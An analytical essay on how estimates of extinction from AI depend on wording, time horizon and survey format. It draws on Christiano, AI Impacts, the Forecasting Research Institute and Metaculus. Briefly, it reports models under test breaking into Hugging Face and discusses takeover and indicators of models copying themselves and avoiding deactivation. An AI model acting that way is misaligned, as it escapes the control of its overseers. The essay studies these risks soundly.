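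Some obstacles that remain despite fast progress would restrain a hostile AI much less than they restrain a hospital. A hospital obeys the law and waits for regulators to approve a new treatment, but an AI trying to take power, or a terrorist using one, would not wait for permission. Physical limits apply to both, since neither the hospital nor the AI can test a drug before someone has made it or run a factory before someone has built it. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger where AI would need new machines and experiments than where it could misuse what already exists.

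AI can also cause harm before a product is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. Better containment might have prevented the break-in, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside controls. Still, the incident shows that a capable system can do damage long before businesses have reorganised their work around it.

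Kapoor and colleagues want societies to prepare for shocks they fail to prevent, and call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The earlier essay recommends stronger cyber defences, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which would all be useful whichever side is right about superintelligence. It also favours making powerful AI widely available, so that defenders can use it and no single company controls it. That would be dangerous if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because nobody could recall a superintelligence once thousands of people had copies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the conflict and advise governments to be ready to change course.

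Resilience could greatly reduce deaths in a pandemic or a war, making it more likely that some people survive. It would help much less against an AI that had already taken control of the institutions people were relying on to recover.

The argument from slow change also covers only part of the century. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world in which people spend much of their working lives supervising AI. That world might last for decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they "do not know" what would follow it.

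## How the meaning of extinction changes the estimates

Pessimists and sceptics disagree about what AI will do, but their estimates would differ even if they agreed, because they are estimating the probability of different outcomes. Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of outcome matters. In 2023 he published separate probabilities for several events that people might mean when they ask about a really bad outcome from AI. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

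| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

A reporter could truthfully give Christiano's estimate of "the risk from AI" as 11% or as 46%. None of his four figures is a probability of extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

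An outcome can never be less probable than a narrower one that it contains. Whenever an AI takeover kills most people, most people have died, so the second figure in the table cannot be lower than the first. In general:

P(broad outcome) = P(narrow outcome) + P(the rest of the broad outcome)

The last term can be zero but not negative. Christiano's first two figures give 20% = 11% + 9%, where the 9% is the chance that most people die without a takeover, perhaps in a war.

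The rule holds only if one outcome lies inside the other. Christiano gives a 20% chance that most people die and a 22% chance of an AI takeover, but either could happen without the other. He could have ranked them the other way without contradicting himself. The chance of at least one of the two is 20 + 22 − 11 = 31%, since both figures include the 11% chance that both happen. That leaves about 15% for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way.

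Christiano gave a 20% probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI. His probability of extinction in that period could be no higher, because extinction would also kill most people. He later told a reader that he had treated the chance of most people dying without a takeover as roughly the chance of extinction, and that this was imprecise. He also asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

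*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless includes the 46% in a list of eleven people's estimates, which it introduces as estimates of extinction risk. The list also has Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei at 10–25%. But according to the quotations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". At least three of the eleven figures therefore refer to something broader than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that definitions of doom vary, but a reader who looks only at the list will probably rank the people by pessimism in the wrong order.

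Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Christiano's 46% is nearly four times Buterin's figure for doom, but his probability of extinction could be little more than twice Buterin's, and may well be lower.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about prevention. Christiano's figures allow for the efforts he expected people to make. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but said it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. All these numbers date from 2023. His September 2026 warning about losing control in the very near term, reported by Chivers, suggests they may no longer represent his view.

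### Surveys that combine extinction with other outcomes

Most surveys offer less detail than Christiano did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Everyone received a question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of three versions of a second question, chosen at random.

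| What AI Impacts asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)", if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 5% |
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |

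The third row breaks the rule about broad and narrow outcomes. Its median is twice the one above it but should be no higher, because loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. But randomly chosen groups of several hundred researchers should hold much the same opinions, so the wording probably caused the difference, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

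The difference between the medians also makes the difference in opinion look larger than it is. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Because respondents tend to choose round numbers, a modest shift in opinion that pushes this share past half can move the median from 5% to 10%.

These medians don't measure how likely researchers think literal extinction is. Suppose three researchers give the same answer, 5%, to the question about extinction or disempowerment. One expects any AI that escapes control to kill everyone, so almost all of that 5% is extinction. Another divides it equally between extinction and disempowerment. The third puts extinction at 0.01% and the rest on a future in which people live permanently under AI rule.

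The median probability for extinction alone cannot be above 5%, the median for the joint question, because nobody's probability of extinction can exceed their probability of extinction or disempowerment. It could be 4% or 0.1%. The "extremely bad" question is even vaguer, because it includes an example but no minimum severity. A respondent could count a permanent world dictatorship or a war that killed two billion people.

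Journalists often dropped these qualifications. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 15% of the researchers she contacted responded, but that is fairly typical for a survey of this size. Her defence is persuasive on these points, so it is unlikely that a small group of committed pessimists produced the 5%.

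Grace accepts that the survey's 5% figure does not separate extinction from disempowerment. She chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She also sees some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of the figure, since some respondents wrote about other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

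A smaller survey in February 2026 has the same ambiguity. Its 59 respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields who attended the Summit on Existential Security. They gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause, including nuclear war.

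Respondents' comments show that they read the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third thought disempowerment would make extinction quite likely, which would leave little difference between the two halves of the question. The 25% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so quoting it as these leaders' probability of extinction leaves out half the question. The respondents were also self-selected, and most had presumably already concluded that the risks deserved their attention.

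Estimates can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used nearly the same wording as AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Part of the gap may be because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number, and because AI had advanced since 2023. But the largest reason is probably that people who attend an evening about AI risk are unusually worried about it.

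### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model gave a probability, a range and a most likely cause, and Kauk repeated the exercise five times.

The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. The typical estimate rose with a model's price, which tends to track capability, from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, although it raised the upper end of the range that models gave.

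The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is correct. Models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include the results of earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. Kauk concludes that their estimates are unlikely to be independent judgements. Answers from 241 models may therefore provide little more information than answers from a handful. The higher estimates from more expensive models are harder to explain as simple copying, but price is only a rough guide to capability.

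The models' 10% estimate also combines extinction with disempowerment. Here, at least, a researcher could easily separate the two by asking the same models about each one on the same day.

### Defining extinction by a number

Some forecasters avoid the ambiguity by setting a threshold for the number of survivors. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the user lbiii (2024) asks whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The forecast stood at 2%.

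Defining extinction as a population below 5,000 makes the question easier to settle but changes its meaning. If 4,000 people survived, that would count as extinction, although humanity would still exist. The chance of falling below 5,000 must therefore be at least as high as the chance that everyone dies. The difference is small for someone who expects AI to make the whole planet uninhabitable, but could be large for someone who expects a pandemic that misses remote places.

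Higher population thresholds are much poorer substitutes for extinction. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave only a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100, a drop of about 95% from today's level.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants gave separate forecasts for human extinction and for a global catastrophe that would kill hundreds of millions of people. Participants included experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director reports that the experts' probability of extinction from all causes was about six times the superforecasters',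 but their probability of global catastrophe was only about twice as high.

### An experiment with the form of the answer

The institute also surveyed members of the public, recruiting 912 college graduates online and asking them for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

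The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again, showing them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), an American dying from lightning in their lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). This time people answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

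For AI, the second answer is smaller by a factor of:

0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government that believed the 2% estimate would have reason to make AI its highest priority, but if it believed the lower one, it would have reason to spend the money on road safety instead.

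The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The examples may have influenced people as well as informed them. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. These people may have had no particular number in mind and picked the lowest option just to say that extinction is very unlikely.

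Percentages have a similar problem, because people rarely use any below 1%. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Many people who call themselves worried give lower figures.

Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After Karger gave her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Stings are much easier to estimate than extinction because there are records to check against.

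Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they can hardly have meant a tiny number. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who have not. These are good reasons to think that researchers' estimates would change less between formats than the public's did. How much less is unknown, because when Karger spoke in 2024 the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Until somebody does, the public's 2% and 1 in 30 million should both count as poor measures of what people believe.

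### Terms that are too vague and terms that are too strong

Suppose two people each see a 3% chance that AI causes extinction and a 27% chance that people survive but permanently lose their influence. Asked for a p(doom), one says 30% and the other says 3%, because only the first counts the loss of influence as doom. They may argue about alignment even though they disagree only about what "doom" means. Two others may both say 10% and never discover that one means extinction and the other means people living comfortably but without influence.

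Sebastian Benthall makes a more technical version of this complaint. Analysts of ordinary disasters often calculate risk as

R = H × E × V

where *H* is the probability of a hazard such as a flood, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable those things are. Benthall argues that warnings about AI leave all three unclear. If AI helps someone make a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI matters because it makes the virus cheaper or brings it forward. When Geoffrey Hinton suggests asking a chicken what it is like not to be the apex intelligence, he has moved from death to domination, which exposes something different to loss.

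Benthall infers that people who fear engineered viruses should treat public health as equally urgent whether a person or an AI designs the virus. That is reasonable, but AI's role still matters. If AI makes such a virus possible 50 years earlier, the world may not yet have the vaccines and surveillance it would otherwise have had. His objection is a better reason to state the cause and the outcome precisely than to stop asking about AI.

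A strong term such as "extinction" removes much of the vagueness but can exclude too much. The RAND team sensibly set aside lesser disasters in its study of whether AI could kill everyone, but this excluded even a disaster that killed seven billion people. An official who read only that extinction was very unlikely might conclude there was little to prepare for.

Strong terms can also put people off answering. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' 2023 questions and declined to take part. His objections went beyond the word "extinction". He thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam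 took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

The results will overstate the field's concern if researchers who find the questions misconceived tend not to respond. Grace acknowledges that this happens but expects the effect to be small. AI Impacts gave people who declined the 2024 survey a quick way to explain why, but only twelve out of many thousands did so, which is too few to show how large the effect is. Two of the twelve mentioned wanting to avoid the consequences of such research. The high completion rate is better evidence, since it shows that very few people who started the survey quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

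### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think better wording would not help, because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of such an unprecedented event. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. An insurer can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

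A superforecaster's success in predicting elections is almost no evidence about whether that person's probability of extinction should be 1% or 0.0001%. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, while a second also knows the true probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet such rare events make up so little of a normal record that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with 95% confidence under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

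The economist and journalist Tim Harford has a more practical objection. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he recalls a mainframe computer company whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have been of little use to them. Likewise, a government cannot tell from a probability of doom which disaster to prepare for.

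Harford also notes that forecasters normally improve by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting, which does not work for human extinction because no one would be left to learn from the result. One project he describes, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI forecasters to predict a range of losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Smaller disasters can be observed, but they may be a poor guide to extinction if extinction requires a superintelligence and they do not.

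Grace replies that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about it ending humanity, and her survey showed that this was false. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on some view of how dangerous it is. She does not claim that the guesses of many informed people are reliable, but she would rather hear them than leave the matter to whoever happens to be in charge.

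Her first reply is right, because a survey can be good evidence of what researchers believe even if their beliefs are poor evidence about the future. Her second reply shows that a government needs some view of the danger, but not that a median of 5% is a good basis for one. The government does not need an exact figure if a precaution would be worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but if the precaution is worth taking only above 3%, these surveys cannot show whether to take it. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about policies that depend on the exact probability, but policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities can still be justified.

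*A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends probabilities on different grounds, as a way for people to communicate their expectations more clearly. On this view, forecasting exercises help governments mainly by identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe. "Very unlikely" might mean one in ten to one person and one in a million to another, and using numbers at least exposes the difference. That benefit is lost if it is unclear which outcome a number refers to.

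Yudkowsky, whose own figure is among the highest, also dislikes exchanging p(doom) estimates. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would prefer people to say what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, which would reveal how they think the danger works. Asking about policy may also reveal agreement, since Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still support many of the same measures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But people may want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so their support does not show how likely they think extinction is.

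### A better question

Anyone who still wants a probability of extinction can at least ask for it in a way that avoids most of these problems. The simplest improvement is to ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, as outcomes that cannot both occur. Someone who answers 1% and 9% would have answered 10% to a joint question with the same date and cause, so the results would remain comparable with those of joint surveys. The question also needs to say what counts as human, what AI must have contributed, and whether to allow for people's efforts at prevention. The date could be different, as long as there is one:

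> What is the probability that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains anywhere at the end of 2100, but that some would have remained if nobody had built AI more capable than the systems of 2026? Altered descendants count as human if they could have children with unaltered people, but computer simulations of people do not count. Allow for whatever you expect people to do to prevent this outcome. What is the probability that humans are still alive at that date but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the future, and would have kept it if nobody had built such AI? Give each answer as a percentage and as "1 in X", and check that the two agree.

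## How the length of the period changes the probability

Extinction by 2100 is at least as likely as extinction by 2036, because the longer period includes the shorter one. How much the extra years add depends on whether the danger recurs every year or comes mostly at one time. A 10% chance within a decade, which is close to Hubinger's estimate, could mean 11% by 2100 if most of the danger falls in that decade, or 54% if the annual risk stays constant.

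### A danger that recurs every year

The *hazard rate*, *h*, is the chance that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate is the same every year, humanity has a chance of 1 − *h* of surviving each one, and the probability of extinction within *T* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

A 10% chance in ten years means that (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05%. At that rate, the chance of extinction in the 74 years to the end of 2100 is:

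1 − (1 − 0.0105)⁷⁴ ≈ 54%

Simply multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, which is too high because humanity can die out only once.

Changing the period by even a few years changes the probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" correctly, but then restates his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Less than half of Hubinger's decade falls before the end of 2030. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years implies about 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over ten years. The error may come from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which was circulating at the time. It more than doubles the estimate Shendruk criticizes, but does not affect the main argument, that such numbers are hunches with no measurement behind them.

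A constant rate is a poor model for the risk of extinction from AI, because AI systems and people's defences change every year. The rate was practically zero in 1990, and it could rise steeply and later fall. A constant rate is reasonable for large asteroids, which hit the Earth about as often in one century as in another.

Uncertainty about the annual risk also affects how the probability of extinction grows over time. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI carries a 5% risk of extinction every year, and an 80% chance that it carries none. The chance of extinction is then about 8% in ten years and just under 20% by 2100. Someone who knew only the 8% figure and assumed a constant annual risk would calculate 46% by 2100. The estimates differ because each year of survival makes it more likely that AI carries no risk.

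### A single dangerous transition

Extinction might instead depend on one event, such as the arrival of superintelligence. If the deaths would follow quickly, the probability of extinction by a given date is:

P(extinction) = P(transition by that date) × P(extinction if the transition happens)

Suppose two people agree that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. One sees a 90% chance that it arrives by the date in question, and the other sees a 5% chance:

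0.90 × 0.20 = 18%

0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

The two people agree on how dangerous superintelligence is, but their estimates differ by a factor of 18. One person who expects superintelligence by 2100 but not by 2030 could also give the same two figures for those dates. That person's estimate will never exceed 20%, however long the period, because humanity faces the danger only once.

Two people can also agree about the next decade but disagree about the century. The two forecasters described earlier both put the probability of extinction within ten years at about 11%, although one thought superintelligence had a 12% chance of killing everyone and the other thought it had a 90% chance. If both are sure that superintelligence will exist well before 2100, their estimates of the probability of extinction by then are 12% and 90%.

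### Which model fits which view

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would almost always lead to human extinction. On their view, the probability of extinction by a given date is close to the probability that someone has built superintelligence shortly before then. Ten more years without superintelligence would not reassure them, because the danger would still lie ahead.

Greenblatt also expects a transition, but thinks many people could survive it. He counts deaths caused by an AI takeover up to 300 years afterwards, so a forecast that stops at 2100 could leave out some of the extinctions he includes. A decline caused by low birth rates would take even longer. The hazard rate for extinction would be zero for centuries, then rise as the last small populations died out.

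The sceptics use different models of the risk. Bentham's Bulldog multiplies the chances that successive safeguards fail during one transition. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk more like a recurring hazard, which societies can reduce each year by improving their defences. The danger that terrorists will use AI to make a disease also fits this second model, since a new group could try every year. But the risk need not stay the same from year to year, which is why Harms rejected his own figure of 63% over a century.

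### The 2022 tournament

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If the risk is constant over those 78 years, the experts' figure is about 1 in 2,600 a year and the superforecasters' about 1 in 20,000. At the experts' rate, the risk over a decade would be 0.4%, about a twenty-fifth of Hubinger's estimate.

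The superforecasters evidently thought that most of the risk lay decades away and depended on much more powerful AI. At a constant annual rate, their figure of 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.04% by 2030, but their median for 2030 was 0.0001%, nearly 400 times lower. They also more than quadrupled their estimate for 2100 when the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to transform the economy would arrive by 2070. Dividing the 0.38% evenly across the century would therefore overstate the danger they saw in the 2020s and understate the danger they saw later.

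### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

To investigate why the two groups disagreed, the Forecasting Research Institute held an *adversarial collaboration* in April and May 2023, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in particular fields. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the probability above 10%.

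The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with an opponent in which they tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

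Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. It did not count as a catastrophe if everyone chose to become a digital being.

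The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the highest among the sceptics (2%). Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not show how widely opinion varies among researchers in general.

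Few participants disagreed only about whether some small group would survive. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, again by 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The concerned group's estimate was still 32 times the sceptics', down from about 170 times.

### Changing the outcome and the period together

The two groups came much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of them at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The set covered:

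- extinction, whether through human misuse of AI, by an AI's intention or by accident;
- the loss of at least half of the 2023 population;
- very low well-being, meaning that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored 5.7.

The groups expected these outcomes at very different times. The annual rates in this table follow from the medians if each outcome is the first of its kind:

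| Period | Concerned group | Rate per year | Sceptics | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's estimate of annual risk falls after 2100 to less than a tenth of its earlier level, which fits the view that humanity faces a single transition this century and then either suffers a catastrophe or is nearly safe. The sceptics' estimate rises slightly in the next century and then declines. These figures are rough, because medians of separate questions need not add up. The sceptics' three medians total almost 40%, but the median sceptic saw a 70% chance that none of the outcomes would happen, which puts their overall figure at 30%.

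The organisers changed both the outcome and the period, so the final figures do not show that the sceptics expect much the same disaster as the concerned group, only later. Widening the outcome, with the deadline still at 2100, raised the concerned group's figure from 20% to 35% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 7.6%. Lengthening the period then raised them to 40% and 30%. Most of the convergence in the ratio between the two figures came from the wider outcome, but that change increased the gap from 20 percentage points to 27, and only the longer period narrowed it.

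The groups were also worried about different things. For the period up to 2100, the sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%, while those for population loss and very low well-being add up to 7.5%. Their largest single worry was people using AI to cause great harm, for example by creating a worldwide surveillance state. The concerned group's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, about twice its total for the other outcomes. Nobody asked either group about extinction alone over a thousand years, so the sceptics' 30% is not their estimate of the chance that AI will eventually kill everyone.

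Summaries can hide differences between forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* lists the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by 2100, and two lines later reports that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who compares them may think that the longer period alone raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.38% to 30%. The 30% was for a different outcome and came from a smaller group in a later project.

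### Why the groups expected different dates

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

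The gap of 405 years is surprising because the groups agreed about when AI would become very capable. The concerned group saw an 88% chance, and the sceptics a 90% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If that is the dangerous transition, timing explains almost none of their disagreement about existential catastrophe. Dividing each group's estimate by its chance of such AI gives the approximate risk if it arrives:

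0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

But if the danger begins only when AI displaces humans, timing could explain much more of the disagreement, since the sceptics mostly expect displacement to happen long after 2100.

The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and machines might take much longer to become good at physical work than at thinking. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive, which the median sceptic considered about 20% likely by 2100. One sceptic said their estimate would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because a misaligned superintelligence would take time to develop and more time to kill everyone.

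Another sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, asked why an AI that could live for ever would hurry. Blake suggested that it might sterilise people slowly, and that forecasters might be imagining a quick killing mainly because a human lifetime is easier to think about. A moderator replied that the universe is expanding, so an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some by waiting. The moderator added that people might build a rival to it. Blake's argument is a better reason to doubt extinction by 2100 than to doubt that it will ever happen.

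The concerned group thought that human-level AI would soon speed up its own development, and that it could act through people and computers without waiting for robots. The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began with a world that usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require many things to go wrong. Because many large mammals died out after humans arrived, the concerned group thought it was survival that would require many things to go right. Neither comparison shows how long extinction would take. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the continents, and whether AI would need decades or centuries is disputed.

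### What experts forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts judged whether AI would cause a global catastrophe (more than 10% of people dying within five years) in each of two possible worlds. In the "slow" world, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the "rapid" world, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

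| Global catastrophe from AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are cumulative, so the 10% for 2100 includes the 5% for 2050. Taking each date as the end of the year, they imply the following average risk per year:

| Years | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
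| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

If progress is rapid, the experts' median forecasts imply an annual risk of about 1 in 450 until 2050 and half that afterwards. This fits neither a constant risk throughout the century nor a short transition after which people are safe. But medians can hide sharper individual forecasts. If some experts expect one dangerous moment in 2032 and others expect one in 2060, the group will appear to expect danger spread over decades.

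The panel's forecasts depend on which world arrives. *Introducing LEAP*, about the same panel, reports that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say that AI in 2030 best matched the rapid scenario. That is a prediction about colleagues' answers, not a 23% probability of rapid progress. If we nevertheless treat it as one, and assume slow progress in every other case, the chance of global catastrophe by 2100 is:

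0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 4%

The true average would be somewhat higher if progress fell between the two scenarios.

Hubinger's estimate conflicts with the panel's, and differences in wording or dates cannot explain the gap. Even with rapid progress, the panel's figures imply only about a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2036. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction over the same period at more than 10%, even though extinction is a much narrower outcome and almost any extinction within a decade would also be a global catastrophe.

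### How little the near-term indicators closed the gap

Participants in the 2023 collaboration tried to find events that would show by 2030 who was closer to the truth. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of existential catastrophe would change if it happened.

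The best indicator was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The concerned group's median probability was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, bring a typical pair of opponents only about one percentage point closer in their estimates of the risk, which differed by about 23 points.

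The indicator would narrow the disagreement mainly if the models turned out not to have these abilities. Yael, a member of the concerned group, initially put the probability at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% if the models had the abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they did not. Blake, a sceptic, would stay at about 0.2% either way. Many sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, and their median would rise tenfold to 1% if the models had the abilities, but they thought that outcome so unlikely that it added little to the expected convergence.

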